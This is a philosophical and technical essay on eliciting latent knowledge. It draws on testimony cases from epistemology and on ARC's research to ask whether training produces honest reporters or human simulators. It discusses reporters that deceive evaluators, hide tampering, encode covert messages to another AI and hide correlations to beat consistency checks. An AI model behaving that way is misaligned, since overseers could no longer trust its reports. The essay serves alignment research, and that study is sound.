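The user's own abilities matter too, though they aren't the main reason the user gets a correct answer. In an example that Pritchard adapts from Jennifer Lackey, Jenny arrives in an unfamiliar city, asks the first person she meets for directions, and believes the correct answer. Most philosophers think she gains knowledge, although her success is mainly due to the other person's abilities. This is a problem for Greco's version but not for Pritchard's, which requires only that Jenny's abilities contribute significantly. They do, because she would have ignored an obvious tourist or clearly absurd directions.

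A user can check a reporter's answers for plausibility in the same way, but this offers little protection against a human simulator, which gives whatever answer a person would find believable.

Jenny's informant knew the way. According to a common view of testimony, this is essential, because a hearer can't get knowledge from a speaker who doesn't have it. Graham and Bachman (2019), in *Counterexamples to Testimonial Transmission*, compare such a hearer to a penniless person in a bar who relies on an equally penniless friend to pay the bill. They also collect the examples philosophers have used against this view, many of them Lackey's.

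In the best-known case, Mrs. Smith teaches at a Catholic school that requires her to cover evolution and keep her opinions to herself. She is a devout creationist, but she teaches from accurate notes that she prepares from reliable sources. Her pupils seem to learn facts about evolution from her, although she doesn't believe them and so doesn't know them.

Lackey's consistent liar, Bertha, has a brain lesion that makes her lie about the animals she sees. A surgeon can't repair it, so he secretly creates another lesion that distorts her perception to match her lies. Now, nearly every time she sees a deer, she believes it is a horse and tells people she saw a deer. Lackey thinks that someone who believes her can come to know that there was a deer nearby.

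According to Philosophy Now's review of Lackey's *Learning from Words*, the dominant view treats a statement as a means of expressing the speaker's belief, whereas Lackey holds that hearers learn from the words themselves. In another review of the book, Zimmerman (2008) agrees that people can learn from speakers who don't believe what they say, provided the testimony is reliable, safe and sensitive and the hearer isn't in a Gettier case. On this view, learning from someone depends on their reliability as a speaker rather than as a believer.

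Lackey's examples don't involve AI, but they suggest that a reporter might pass on knowledge without being honest. Mrs. Smith's statements contradict her beliefs, yet her pupils learn from them. The human simulator doesn't aim to convey the predictor's view either, but a user might still learn from it. In the plain case, if the user has seen neither the plan nor the video and hidden tampering is a remote possibility, the simulator's "yes" is true, safe and sensitive. By Lackey's standard, the user can then learn from it that the diamond is there.

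The parallel with Mrs. Smith is less exact than it seems. Her notes come from other people's work, so they can be right even though she is wrong. The simulator works from a video that the predictor forecasts, so if the predictor is badly wrong about the room, the forecast will often be wrong too.

Bertha's fault is almost the reverse of the simulator's. Her statements rarely match her beliefs, but they depend on those beliefs in a regular way and track the facts. The simulator's answers match the predictor's representation while the camera works, but stop tracking it when someone replaces the feed. A reporter built like Bertha might even count as a direct translator. If an internal state occurs when a deer is present and leads the system to report a deer, there seems to be little reason to interpret that state as representing a horse.

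### The limit on what a simulator can convey

Whatever knowledge a user gains from the human simulator, it can't go beyond what the video and the actions support. Let *x* stand for the actions and the video together, and *s*(*x*) for the simulator's answer. Because *x* completely determines the answer,

P(diamond there | *x*, *s*(*x*)) = P(diamond there | *x*)

Someone who has already drawn every conclusion that *x* supports therefore learns nothing more about the diamond from the simulator.

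In the earlier example, 200 plans are too complex to follow and lead to a good picture, but half of them hide a theft. Someone who knows only that the search chose one of these plans should think there is a 50% chance that the diamond is there. The simulator answers "yes" for all 200, so its answer leaves the chance at 50%. If the predictor represents every theft, the translator answers "yes" only for the 100 safe plans, so its "yes" raises the chance to 100%.

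Real people don't draw every conclusion that their evidence supports, so a simulator can still be informative. Christiano and colleagues imagine a camera with a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. Someone watching the video might consider vulnerabilities 12, 90 and 17 and find no sign of an attack, although the plan exploits number 9. A reporter that reasoned as a human does, but more thoroughly, could check all hundred and warn the viewer. But it would still miss an attack that relied on a fact about transistors that no person understands.

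An ordinary simulator is also useful to someone who can't watch the screen, just as a colleague describing the picture over the phone would be.

The user doesn't gain knowledge just because the predictor has the right information. In another of Lackey's examples, Jill tells Phil that she has seen an orca. She has seen one, and we can suppose she says so because she knows it. But she wants to promote a whale-watching business and would have said the same even if she hadn't seen one. Lackey denies that Phil gains knowledge. In Stephen Wright's version, the speaker also knows her statement is true, but she makes it only because it serves her interests.

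Graham and Bachman point out that these examples have different causes, and the vault cases differ in the same way. In the hard-plan case, the simulator's answer comes from the predictor's representation through a working camera, but it would have been the same if the search had returned a hidden theft, as with Jill's report. In the stored-picture case, the predictor also represents the diamond correctly, but this doesn't affect the answer, as in Wright's version.

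### Speakers and instruments

Robert Audi and Elizabeth Fricker reply to Lackey that her hearers may gain knowledge, but not by relying on the speaker. People can predict the weather from an animal's behaviour if they have learned that the two go together, and the animal doesn't need to know anything about the weather. Similarly, someone who has found that Bertha's reports match the local wildlife can use them as a sign of which animals are nearby.

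Defenders of the counterexamples answer that Lackey's hearers haven't worked out any such correlation. A pupil in Mrs. Smith's class could have exactly the same thoughts as a pupil who learns in the ordinary way from a teacher who believes in evolution. If the ordinary pupil relies on the teacher, so does Mrs. Smith's pupil, because replacing the teacher doesn't change the pupil's state of mind.

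A user can likewise treat a reporter as an instrument or take its word. Pritchard describes the difference by comparing Jenny with someone who reads a road sign in a city. The sign reader has many independent reasons to think that such signs are correct, whereas Jenny mostly trusts her informant. To use a reporter as an instrument, a user needs reasons to think that its answers match the facts in the present conditions. The reporter's record provides such reasons for plans that people can follow, but not for the hard-plan case. Taking the reporter's word doesn't require them, but whether the user gains knowledge that way still depends on what produced the answer.

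A good instrument may not be enough for knowledge either. In an example from Alvin Goldman, someone reaches into a box of thermometers and happens to take the only one that works. All the others are stuck at 98°F, which happens to be the person's temperature. Goldman denies that they learn their temperature from the working thermometer, since they could easily have picked a broken one. The user of a direct translator is in a similar position if training could just as easily have produced a simulator.

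### Whether the speaker has to know

Some philosophers defend the traditional view by looking beyond the immediate speaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* attributes to Dummett, Faulkner, Fricker and Burge the view that the first speaker in a chain of testimony must have knowledge from a source other than testimony. This view accounts for the case of Mrs. Smith, because her notes come from biologists who know that what she teaches is true.

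Peter Graham responded with the case of a creationist teacher who finds a fossil on a school trip. The teacher works out from his training that an extinct creature lived there millions of years ago, and tells the children so without believing it. Nobody knew this particular fact before, so if the children learn it, they are the first to know. A user of the simulator in the plain case may also be the first to know that the diamond is there, if nobody has watched the video and the predictor doesn't count as knowing it.

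Tyler Burge replies that the knowledge behind the children's belief is spread across several people, since other scientists know what fossils show and the teacher applies their results. One could describe the plain case similarly. People know how to tell from a picture whether a diamond is on its pedestal, and the simulator applies their way of reasoning to the predictor's forecast.

Fricker and Faulkner also argue that relying on a speaker involves believing that the speaker knows, so if the speaker doesn't know, the hearer's belief rests on a falsehood and isn't knowledge. This makes the traditional view depend on the "no false lemmas" condition, which has well-known counterexamples. Others reserve "testimonial knowledge" for knowledge that a speaker already had. That makes the principle true by definition, but it doesn't show that the user lacks knowledge of the diamond.

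Yu (2026), in *Testimonial Knowledge without Speaker Knowledge*, denies that the immediate speaker must know, mainly because of another of Lackey's examples. Millicent's eyesight is normal, but a neurosurgeon has convinced her that it isn't. She still believes what she sees, and tells her friend Bradley that there was a badger in a field. The false warning undermines her knowledge, but Bradley hasn't heard it, so he can learn about the badger from her. Yu proposes that the hearer needs an "epistemically adequate communicative route to truth". A speaker's knowledge usually provides one, but reliable institutions and other safeguards can too.

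A user of the human simulator can learn the truth through the camera in the plain case, where the camera works, but not in the stored-picture case. ELK, however, requires a way to learn what the predictor represents, even when that is false.

Wright's own defence of the traditional view is closer to what ELK needs. He requires the speaker to have a justification for the statement, rather than knowledge of it, and to make the statement *because of* that justification. Mrs. Smith meets this condition because she has good evidence for evolution and teaches what it supports. In the stored-picture case, the predictor's model of the failed theft supports the claim that the diamond is there. The translator says "yes" because of that model, while the simulator says "yes" for a different reason.

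## First point of dispute: whether scoring answers can select the honest reporter

Applying a condition like Wright's requires knowing why the reporter gave its answer. Ordinary training scores only the answers. Researchers disagree about whether such training is likely to produce a direct translator anyway.

The optimistic view is that a reporter trained on situations people understand will also answer honestly about situations they don't. Christiano and colleagues think that some people who are hopeful about AI alignment implicitly expect this to work, even for very intelligent systems. The hope has some basis, since a reporter that has learned to read the diamond's location from the predictor's variables on a simple plan can use the same method on a complicated one without further labels.

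But the human simulator's method carries over just as well. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives the example of a model that learns to judge whether pieces of code are correct. A human engineer labels every training example correctly, so the model gets a perfect score in training whether it has learned to judge correctness or to predict the engineer's verdict. Later, the model sees code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find. It will reject the code if it has learned to judge correctness, but accept it if it has learned to predict the engineer's verdict.

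More labels help only if the two reporters would answer the new questions differently. Suppose someone opens the vault after every plan and records where the diamond is. In the hard-plan and stored-picture cases, the diamond is there and both reporters answer that it is, so the simulator's lucky answer scores as well as the translator's. Only the hidden-theft case lowers the simulator's score, but a person who labels that case from the video will get it wrong.

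### Labels from better-informed people

Christiano and colleagues consider three ways to label situations that would fool an ordinary observer. For each, they describe a reporter that would score as well as the translator in training and still hide some thefts.

One way is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to trick the people watching, and label the result. In the example of the camera with a hundred vulnerabilities, an operator who exploits number 9 knows the camera was hacked and will label it that way even if every observer overlooks that vulnerability. The operator's advantage can be very large. For example, someone who encrypts a text knows what it says, but an equally clever observer might need an impossibly long time to work it out.

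A reporter that simulates the observer now gets many answers wrong, but the more thorough simulator, which checks all hundred vulnerabilities, gets them right. The example therefore doesn't favour the translator over the thorough simulator. If the predictor correctly expects a false picture, it must have detected the trick behind it, and a reporter that does its best at human reasoning should detect it too. If the predictor misses the trick, the translator will also give the wrong answer.

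The thorough simulator fails when an attack relies on physics that no person understands. Although no human operator could have planned such an attack, the simulator could treat it as something the operator found by accident, and answer as a surprised operator would.

The operator could therefore use AI assistants to learn more about the world. The assistants might mislead people, so researchers have proposed safeguards such as debate and iterated amplification, which break a hard task into pieces small enough for a person to check. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these safeguards work. An operator who has learned the relevant physics can then carry out the new attack and label it correctly.

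ARC objects that training a model to predict something may take much less computation than explaining it to people. AlphaFold, for example, predicts how proteins fold, but a system that could also explain why they fold that way might take far more computation to train. ARC wants a solution that needs only slightly more computation than training the system without safeguards. Within that limit, human science might not catch up with the predictor. A reporter that reasons like the best-informed people would then pass every test and miss whatever their science can't explain.

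This counterexample is weaker than the previous one because it depends on the budget. Christiano and colleagues claim only that nobody has shown that people doing science can learn everything that training can, and they admit that someone might.

A more radical proposal, imitative generalisation, is to search directly for the change to people's model of the world that would most improve their predictions. People would adopt the new model and use it to label examples. Because this search can use the same techniques that trained the predictor, it might find equally good models with a similar amount of computation.

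However, the best model might consist entirely of unfamiliar variables, with none representing the diamond. People who adopted it could then predict every pixel of the video without being able to say where the diamond is. Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the program for our own universe from aliens who simulate it. People might work out in a few years which parts of the program correspond to familiar things, although discovering its rules unaided would have taken tens of thousands of years. But that leaves ARC's original problem, which is how people would recognise the right correspondence.

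Each proposal would still catch some thefts that ordinary labels miss, so it could make a real vault safer. The first two extend what people understand, but the simulator can adapt to that new understanding, much as Zagzebski's recipe produces a new Gettier case for each added condition.

### When the labels are wrong

So far the labels have been correct. If they contain mistakes, the effect on training depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose a training set has a million examples, and in 100 of them a false picture fooled the person who labelled the example. The translator disagrees with those 100 labels, while the simulator predicts them and gets a perfect score, so training that minimises errors will favour the simulator.

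Now suppose the 100 mistakes are random slips of the keyboard. Neither reporter can predict them, so both lose the same number of points. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* calls such mistakes noisy and predictable ones learnable. Modelling the person who makes the mistakes earns a system points only if the mistakes are learnable.

Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the damage. One is a more forgiving score that penalises an answer only if a person is sure that an alternative is better. This stops the simulator from gaining points by copying arbitrary habits, but it doesn't help when people are confidently wrong. To handle those cases, one could train an AI critic to point out how a person might have been fooled, and discard any example that leaves the person unsure.

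Using fewer examples would also help. If 10,000 examples are enough to train a translator and the error rate is 1 in 100,000, there is about a 90% chance that the set contains no errors. With a billion examples, the error rate would have to be around one in a billion for a reasonable chance of no errors. But some ways of learning from fewer examples could make matters worse. If the reporter can reuse parts of the predictor, it can also reuse the predictor's model of human behaviour, which makes it easier to simulate a person.

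According to Christiano and colleagues, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, has emphasized labelling errors more than they do. They consider errors the more manageable problem, because a method that favoured the translator when the labels were perfect would probably still work with a few mistakes. The harder problem for them is that both reporters score equally well on perfect labels.

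### Preferring simple or fast reporters

One way to break the tie is to penalise complexity. A human simulator must contain a whole model of human reasoning, whereas a translator only needs to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor. One could also train a separate reporter for a single question, such as where the diamond is. A translator for that question would need only a few concepts, while a simulator would still need most of its model of a person.

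ARC's Game of Life example shows why this might fail. The inhabitants know of an object of size five that moves diagonally, and they know roughly how often such objects appear. A simulator has to store these beliefs, whereas a translator has to store the object's exact pattern of live cells. That pattern is only five cells here, so the translator may well be simpler.

Suppose instead that the moving object has a million cells. The inhabitants' beliefs about it are hardly more complicated, because they still concern its size, direction and speed. But the translator now has to store a million cells. Christiano and colleagues assume that the translator's complexity grows in proportion to the number of cells and that the simulator's grows more slowly. If so, a preference for simplicity will select the simulator once the objects are large enough. This depends on the patterns having no shorter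 description. A regular pattern might fit in a few lines of code, however many cells it has.

The same example can be used against a preference for speed. To check whether the object is present, the translator compares every cell with the pattern. The simulator works with counts of cells, so if larger objects come with coarser counts, its work grows more slowly with object size than the translator's does.

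The translator has one lasting speed advantage: it can reuse what the predictor has already computed about what is happening, while the simulator has to infer it again from the video. This makes the translator faster only if the simulator's human reasoning takes more computation than translation, which also takes longer as the predictor grows. Even a brief check of each variable takes a lot of computation in a predictor with 10¹³ variables.

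The training questions would therefore have to be difficult for the simulator but already solved by the predictor. Decrypting a message is difficult for the simulator, but the predictor probably can't do it either, in which case neither reporter can answer. Christiano and colleagues can't rule out a clever set of questions that gives the translator a large enough advantage, and they find this more hopeful than the approaches earlier in their report.

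The researchers would also accept a partial success, in which the fastest reporter translates some answers and uses shortcuts for the rest. If people could identify the shortcuts, they could remove them and keep the translator. The researchers think it plausible, though less than 50% likely, that they could improve the penalties enough for a typical bad reporter to contain such a translator.

A preference for simplicity or speed might select the translator, but only because the translator happens to be simple or fast. With a different predictor, the same preference could select the simulator, and the reporter would score the same on the training questions.

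### Checking answers against each other

One can look for suspicious patterns across many answers instead of scoring each answer separately. One example is the negative correlation that the simulator produces when there is a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance that the vault stops the robber.

A person who doesn't understand how the plan helps with tampering gives tampering and a successful defence a 1% chance each. The person therefore expects the diamond to look safe about 2% of the time, while the predictor's estimate is about 50%. If the diamond does look safe, the person puts the chance that both happened at only about 0.5%.

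To get the simulator's overall probabilities, one multiplies the person's conclusions about a safe-looking video by the predictor's probability of such a video. If tampering and defence are independent, the results are as follows:

| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering only | 48.5% | 24.6% |
| Successful defence only | 0.5% | 24.6% |
| Both | 0.5% | 0.25% |
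| Neither | 50.5% | 50.5% |

Christiano and colleagues give the simulator's probability of "both" as 0.5%. That appears to be a slip, because 0.5% is the person's probability after seeing a safe-looking diamond, and only about half of the predicted videos show one. The correct figure is about half of that, or 0.25%. The researchers do include this factor of one half when they calculate the 25% chance of tampering.

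The correction slightly strengthens their argument, because the simulator's figure for "both" is about 1/25 of what it would be if the two events were independent, rather than 1/12.

The "both" row has the same structure as the stored-picture case, since the camera shows a false picture and the diamond is there anyway.

A person could catch the simulator without knowing how the plan helps with tampering. They would see only that the diamond looks safe far more often than they expected, which predicts a negative correlation in the simulator's answers. If the diamond looked safe less often than expected, they would look for a positive correlation.

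But the check has to allow for real correlations. The vault might have enough power to tamper with the camera or to stop the robber, but not both. An honest reporter would then also say that the two rarely happen together. Christiano and colleagues point out that the simulator's correlation would still be more negative than the translator's, but someone who sees only one reporter's answers can't make that comparison.

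A reporter can also learn to hide such correlations. Christiano and colleagues suspect that a reporter can always find some way to cheat, because otherwise consistency checks alone would be enough to determine the truth. When people choose between several consistent stories, they normally also rely on something else, such as a preference for simple theories that have worked before.

Cheating might still take too much computation, because a reporter doesn't know which of its other answers people will compare with the present one and may have to prepare for an enormous number of combinations. Two suspects questioned separately have the same difficulty keeping a false story straight. Similarly, computer scientists have proved that a weak examiner can check many more claims by questioning two provers who can't communicate than by questioning one.

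But the reporter may be able to hide the correlations with less computation. It has to identify where people's expectations are wrong, which it could do by running the predictor many times or by using a smaller model that is only slightly better than a person's. Suppose the human model has size *N*, the smaller model 2*N*, and the predictor 10¹² × *N*, and that the computation needed to run a model is proportional to its size. A million runs of the smaller model would then take one 500,000th as much computation as a single run of the predictor. Christiano and colleagues call their argument far from conclusive and think that some consistency check may yet give the translator a large advantage.

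### Rewarding useful answers

Another option is to reward the reporter when its answers are useful to a second AI system. Many of the 197 proposals that the Alignment Research Center received for its ELK contest suggested this. The second system would try to use the answers for some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state or defending the sensors, and the reporter would earn a reward if the second system succeeded. The random-seed reporter should do badly because its scrambled answers are hard to use.

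But a reporter can be useful to another AI by sending it coded messages. If people ask 20 yes-or-no questions whose answers they don't know, the reporter could use its replies to encode 20 bits of information, enough to distinguish over a million messages. If the true answer to each question is "no" 95% of the time, independently of the others, 20 honest replies carry less than 6 bits. The coded replies may therefore be more useful to the second AI even if many of them are false.

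Some entrants tried to prevent this by restricting the form of the answers and requiring them to be consistent. The Alignment Research Center replied that nothing people observe would constrain some facts, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. One can avoid questions about the moon, but the same problem arises when someone may have replaced the camera feed, because the picture then doesn't constrain what is happening behind it. A reporter could use its answers about such facts for its code. This objection also assumes that the reporter can build such a code easily, so the center awarded prizes to proposals that only this objection could defeat.

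Other entrants proposed penalising a reporter if someone could easily adapt it to predict human beliefs. A human simulator ought to be easy to adapt, because it already contains a model of a person. The center's counterexample is a simulator whose model is so scrambled that extracting it would be harder than building a new one. Like the translator, this simulator would be useless for predicting people, so the penalty wouldn't distinguish the two.

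### A formal model of the problem

Christiano and colleagues argue mostly by constructing counterexamples to particular proposals. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* instead uses causal influence diagrams to prove a general result. A causal influence diagram is a Bayes net in which chance variables describe the world, decision variables represent an agent's choices, and utility variables give its score. The arrows into a decision variable show what the agent can observe when making that choice.

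In the vault, let *Y* be the diamond's location, *D* the reporter's answer, *E* the evaluator's judgement and *U* the score. The diamond's location affects what the evaluator sees, at least while the camera works. But the causal diagram has no arrow directly from *Y* to *U*, because people can't score an answer against a fact they don't observe. The score is 1 if *D* matches *E* and 0 otherwise.

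The diagrams can also represent changes in the world. For example, a system might answer questions about the weather using one station's instruments and be scored using measurements from another station. If it learns that its wind gauge has jammed at "no wind", it should stop repeating that reading and rely on its other instruments. An agent is "robustly capable" if it chooses the best policy after every change of this kind.

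The formal definition of honesty refers to the agent's own model of the world, which may differ from the true one. If *o* is everything the agent observes, the answer *y* is honest if and only if

Pr_A(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ Pr_A(*Y* = *ŷ* | *o*) for every possible answer *ŷ*

where Pr_A stands for probability according to the agent's model. The agent has to give its best guess, but it doesn't have to be confident. If it thinks there is a 51% chance that the diamond is there and a 49% chance that it isn't, the honest answer is "yes".

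An honest answer can be false because the agent lacks information, like the referee whose linesman makes a mistake, or because its model of the world is wrong. A second referee has perfect linesmen but believes they were bribed, so he disregards their report and disallows a good goal. His call is honest but false, even though he had all the information he needed.

The paper's Theorem 4.1 states that an agent's honest and truthful answers coincide under two conditions. First, the agent's observations must leave only one answer with any probability in the true model. Observing the call of a linesman who is right 99% of the time doesn't meet this condition. Second, the agent must be capable enough. The proof uses an earlier result by Richens and Everitt that an agent which performs nearly optimally under a wide enough range of changes must have a nearly correct model of the world. If the correct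 answer has a true probability of 100% and the agent's estimate is off by less than 50 percentage points, the agent still considers that answer the most likely, so its honest answer is true.

A reward for truth can encourage honesty even when the agent is sometimes wrong. If an infallible video review checks all of a referee's calls and he earns a point for each correct one, his best strategy is always to announce his best guess.

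Some scoring rules also encourage forecasters to report their exact probabilities. One common rule sets the penalty as the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who thinks rain is 80% likely expects a penalty of 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16 for forecasting 80%, and a higher penalty of 0.2 × 1² = 0.20 for forecasting 100%.

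But such rules work only if someone later observes the outcome and the forecaster already wants a low penalty. An ELK training method has to *produce* a system that aims to be honest, even when nobody will score its answers.

### The two theorems

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system performs as well as possible in training but competently pursues a different goal elsewhere. This differs from incompetence. A human simulator that fails to report a theft may still predict the person's belief perfectly, and its answer is wrong only relative to what people wanted from it.

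Theorem 5.1 of *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* states that when training includes learnable mistakes, every robustly capable agent will be dishonest and will simulate the evaluator. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent observes, the most likely truth differs from the evaluator's most likely judgement.

To see how the proof works, suppose that in one of the training situations the agent considers it 95% likely that the diamond is gone, and 99% likely that the evaluator will believe it is there. The answer "there" has an expected score of 0.99, and "gone" has 0.01. A capable agent therefore answers "there", even though it believes the diamond is gone. If the evaluator instead made random mistakes 10% of the time, the true answer would still match the evaluator's 90% of the time, and answering honestly would still earn the highest expected score.

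The last step of the proof requires the agent to know the truth where the evaluator is mistaken. Richens and Everitt's result guarantees this for agents that perform well under a wide range of changes. An agent that performs well only in training might share the evaluator's mistaken belief, and its answer would then be false but honest.

Theorem 5.2 is the closest to ARC's original problem because it assumes perfect labels. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations. If the training method does not distinguish between agents that are equally capable in training, it may produce a simulator instead of an honest agent.

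The proof compares two possible goals. One rewards the agent for giving the most likely answer about the diamond, and the other rewards it for matching the evaluator. As long as the evaluator makes no mistakes, the same answers are best for both goals. An agent that competently pursues the second goal everywhere also performs perfectly in training by the standard of the first, so an indifferent method may select it. In the hidden-theft case, the first goal rewards "no" and the second rewards "yes", so the agent says "yes".

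Lemma 1 has the same structure but is more general and doesn't mention honesty. If two goals favour the same behaviour in training but very different behaviour elsewhere, a method that could produce any capable agent could produce one with the wrong goal.

### What the theorems leave open

Both theorems assume that people and the AI use the same set of variables, so a question about the diamond always refers to something in the AI's own model. This leaves out the cases that worried Christiano and colleagues most, in which the AI's concepts don't match ours. The assumption makes the negative result stronger, because scoring answers doesn't guarantee an honest one even when the AI understands the question exactly as people do.

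Theorems 4.1 and 5.1 also assume that the agent's answers affect only its score. In the SmartVault, a "no" makes people reject the plan, so this assumption holds only for questions about what *would* happen if they carried out the plan. Theorem 5.2 doesn't need the assumption, because its proof only has to show that a bad agent exists.

The most important assumption in Theorem 5.2 is indifference, and critics could reasonably say that the result depends mostly on it. If a method may produce any agent that performs perfectly in training, and a simulator does, it follows almost immediately that the method may produce a simulator. The formal model shows which premises this conclusion needs, but it gives no reason to think that real training methods are indifferent.

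*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* calls a method indifferent between two agents if, *for all the developers know*, it may produce either one. The theorem therefore doesn't show that training is likely to produce a simulator. An actual method might reliably produce translators for reasons nobody yet understands. Its developers would then have an honest reporter, but they couldn't know it from a perfect training score alone.

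The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that use the system's internal states. Even when two reporters give identical answers, such a method could penalize one for relying on the predicted video or for being consistent for the wrong reasons, or favor one for being simpler or faster. ARC's counterexamples suggest that the known penalties of this kind won't always favor the translator, but they rely on assumptions about predictors that may not hold for a real one.

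Someone who had to use a powerful system before anyone settled these questions could train several reporters. Christiano and colleagues recommend varying the data and the penalties, and rejecting a plan if *any* reporter's answer indicates that someone has tampered with the camera. If each of ten reporters had an independent 30% chance of being a translator, the chance that at least one was would be 97%. But their chances may not be independent, since people with similar blind spots would train all ten on the same predictor. If simulation is easier to learn than translation for that predictor, all ten could be simulators and fail to report the same theft.

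## Second point of dispute: what trained models report when human belief and truth part

The SmartVault is imaginary, so researchers study the problem in language models, whose internal states they can read directly. They create situations in which the true answer differs from the one a person believes or rewards, and see which answer a reporter gives. These experimental designs come from machine learning, not epistemology, but we can still ask whether each one tests whether the answers track what the model represents, whether they come from that representation, or neither.

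### Models that are wrong for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained language models to answer questions correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt, but to make a systematic mistake on the same questions when "Bob" appears. For example, a model might accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high. The researchers wrote 12 sets of questions and trained eight models on each set separately, producing 96 "quirky" models.

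Bob also mistakes the most populous city in a region for its capital. When the largest city is the capital, the model gives Bob the correct answer, but by the wrong rule, much as the human simulator does in the stored-picture case. A test that counts such answers would overrate a reporter that had learned Bob's rule. In part of their analysis, Mallen and colleagues avoided this by scoring only the questions on which Alice and Bob get different answers.

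Their reporters were linear probes, which multiply each number in the model's internal state by a weight and add up the results. They trained the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. They point out that a probe could fit the training labels by reporting either the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give. These are the same for Alice but differ for Bob.

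The researchers measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. A probe that learned Bob's labels scored 0.53 against the truth, one that learned correct labels from Alice's prompts scored 0.87 on those prompts, and the best method for carrying over from Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones scored 0.79. That method therefore recovered this much of the gap:

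(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 0.76

The researchers report 75%, presumably from unrounded scores. When the training questions weren't restricted to easy ones, the best method recovered 89%.

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the result depends on which layer is probed. Probes on the middle layers mostly followed the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes followed what the model was about to say. Mallen and colleagues recommend using the earliest layer at which a probe does nearly as well as it does at any layer on the kind of question it was trained on. This rule needs no labels from Bob's prompts, but the researchers adopted it partly because they had already used the right answers to see which layers worked.

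This experiment tests whether probes track the truth when the name in the prompt changes the model's answer, and they mostly did. A linear probe can do little reasoning of its own, so a good score also suggests that the model had already worked out the correct answer. But because Alice is always right, a probe that had learned "what Alice would say" would score as well as one that had learned "what is true". The experiment can therefore distinguish truth from Bob's beliefs, but not from the beliefs of a better-informed person.

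The probes were also sensitive to wording. For Mistral 7B, the methods recovered 63% of the gap on average, but only 41% when the researchers phrased the questions in many different ways. Adding a standard closing question, which asked whether the statement was factually correct, brought the average back to 61%.

Mallen and colleagues also tried a simple form of anomaly detection. They recorded the usual pattern of probe scores across all layers on Alice's easy questions and flagged questions that deviated from it. With the best probes, the detector distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an average AUROC of 0.95. It was nearly perfect on almost all the question sets where the models had learned to answer Bob differently, and weaker on those where they hadn't. This suggests that it was responding to the change in how the model was answering, and not just to an unfamiliar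 name.

### Misleading measurements and weak supervisors

In the same year, Fabien Roger and colleagues published *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, whose setup is closer to the vault example. According to Mallen and colleagues, Roger's team trained models on several measurements used as proxies for an outcome, as a camera and a pressure plate are proxies for the diamond's presence. They then trained probes and whole models to predict the outcome itself, using only examples where the measurements were accurate, and tested them on examples where the measurements were wrong.

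This is the step from the plain case to the hidden-theft case, and it tests whether answers track the facts. Mallen and colleagues object that Roger's team did not train the models to know the true outcome. A probe may therefore fail because the model never represented the outcome, which would be a fault in the link from the world to the model rather than in the probe. The quirky models reduce this problem because the same model answers correctly for Alice.

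Weak-to-strong generalisation, which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the human with a weak model. The weak model labels the training questions, making some mistakes, and a stronger model learns from the labels. The strong model might learn to give the correct answers or to predict the weak model's answers. According to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, it avoids some of the weak model's errors but not all. It does better if it first trains on unlabelled examples of the task, which fits the idea that a model learns to give correct answers more easily when the relevant concepts are already prominent in it.

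These results give some support to the expectation that honest reporting will emerge by itself. The impossibility theorems allow a training method to be indifferent between truth and imitation, but the strong model was not. The experiment scores the strong model's answers only against the truth, though, so it doesn't test whether they come from what the model represents or whether they track it. A weak model's errors may also be less regular than a person's, and regular errors are the ones that training rewards a model for copying.

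*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tries to keep a model from absorbing its evaluator's errors by telling it what kind of evaluator it faces. During training, each prompt carries a description of the evaluator, and afterwards the prompt describes a better evaluator than any the model met. In the more relevant of its two experiments, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. The reward depended on a "suggestibility" score *s*:

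| User's answer | Reward if the model says "correct" | Reward if the model says "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| Right | The larger of 1 and *s* | 0 |
| Wrong | *s* | 1 |

In training, *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. In the test, the label described an evaluator with no suggestibility. The false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers the model accepted, averaged 21.6% over nine runs, compared with 47.9% for models given no labels and 47.6% for models given shuffled ones. Six of the nine runs learned to use the label well, while three hardly improved on the original model's rate of 47.4%.

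The design makes the task easier than ELK. With an *s* of 0.6, accepting a wrong answer earns 0.6 and rejecting it earns 1, so the stricter evaluators in training already rewarded honesty. If all values of *s* were equally common, these evaluators made up half the training. A model without labels would have faced an average *s* of 1 and earned as much by accepting a wrong answer as by rejecting it, so it would have had no reason to check the sum. In the vault, a sufficiently well-hidden theft fools every evaluator people can supply, so none of them rewards the model for reporting it. The model would have to extrapolate from evaluators who miss fewer and fewer thefts to one who misses none. It might instead extrapolate to a very careful person, as ARC's more thorough simulator does.

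The paper's other experiment tests political balance, where there is no true answer to compare with human belief. A Llama model trained on articles labelled by slant gave even-handed answers 64.8% of the time when prompted for an unbiased answer, compared with 49.8% when trained without the labels. Before training on any slanted articles, the model had scored 82.0%. Like work on weak-to-strong generalisation, both experiments measure only outputs and don't show where an answer came from.

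### Whether a probe finds truth or human belief

Levinstein and Herrmann had already warned in 2023 that a probe may find a property that merely coincides with truth, and common belief is the obvious candidate. Language models learn by predicting text that people wrote, and people write what they believe, so representing common belief would help a model predict that text whether or not it also represents truth. Suppose a test contains 1,000 statements and most people are wrong about ten of them. A probe for common belief would score 99%, and only those ten statements would distinguish it from a probe for truth.

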